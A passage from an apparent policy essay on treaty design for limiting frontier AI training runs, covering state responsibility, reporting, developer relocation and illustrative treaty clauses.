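A treaty binds only the states that join it, so no rule for assigning responsibility helps when neither state has joined. Other states that are parties could still stop their own companies and citizens from supplying chips, engineers or other help for the training run. That could make the run slower and more expensive, but it would not oblige anyone to end it.

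### What shared responsibility would cost

Duplicate reporting is the most predictable drawback of making both states responsible. If Google DeepMind's English company trained a model in Virginia, then under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, Britain and the United States might both have to report the run and give access to its code and data. Each additional office that handles the code is another place from which someone could steal it. Trager and colleagues similarly warn that states might use a monitoring body to obtain frontier laboratories' technology.

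The developer could instead send one report to the central body, which would tell each responsible state about the planned run and which government was leading the checks. Aviation has a precedent for choosing a lead state. Under Article 83 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, the state where an aircraft is registered can transfer some safety duties to the state of the airline that leases it.

Relocation is a more serious problem, because a duty on home states gives developers a reason to change their home state. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months. A developer that has to build a new site therefore gives its home state some warning, but one that can rent an existing cluster may give almost none. A party could require developers to get permission before they move their registration or send a frontier model abroad. It could not stop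 individual researchers from leaving and starting again, at least not without restrictions that most democracies would reject.

Some governments will object to any duty to regulate business abroad. They did so during the chemical weapons talks, and the final text left out companies' acts abroad. A treaty removes much of the legal objection between its parties, since they have agreed to the arrangement. A host state outside the treaty could still object, especially if the home state gave orders directly to a local subsidiary.

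It would be safer to apply the home-state duty to every member state, and limit what it requires for subsidiaries, than to let reluctant states opt out. An opt-out would probably bring in more members, but developers could then incorporate in the states that had opted out.

### Illustrative wording

The following illustrative clauses show how an agreement could combine these duties. They do not come from any existing draft or treaty.

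1. Each party shall prohibit any training run above the limit that uses chips in its territory. It shall also prohibit its nationals, including companies, from carrying out or assisting such a run anywhere.
2. A company is a national of every party where it is incorporated or has its real seat.
3. If a party's nationals control a foreign company, the party shall require them to take all reasonable steps to prevent that company from carrying out such a run.
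4. A party with the chips in its territory shall inspect them, halt any such run and secure all copies of the model there.
5. If the chips are in a non-party state, each party whose nationals carry out or control the run shall immediately use all lawful powers in its own territory to stop it. If the chips are in a party's territory, the same duty applies 24 hours after that party learns of the run, unless it has halted it.
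6. A developer shall submit one report on each planned run that requires approval to the central body, which shall notify every party responsible under this article.
7. Nothing in this article permits a party to enforce its law in another state's territory without that state's consent.

The 24 hours in clause 5 match the time that Scher and colleagues give a state to admit inspectors to a suspected site. A large cluster could finish a forbidden run sooner, so the clause also depends on approval before training starts and on securing the model afterward.

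Clause 3 leaves the most room for evasion, because it regulates a foreign subsidiary only through its parent. If the parent replaced the directors and cut off funding, but the subsidiary kept training on chips it had already bought, the parent's home state would not be in breach.
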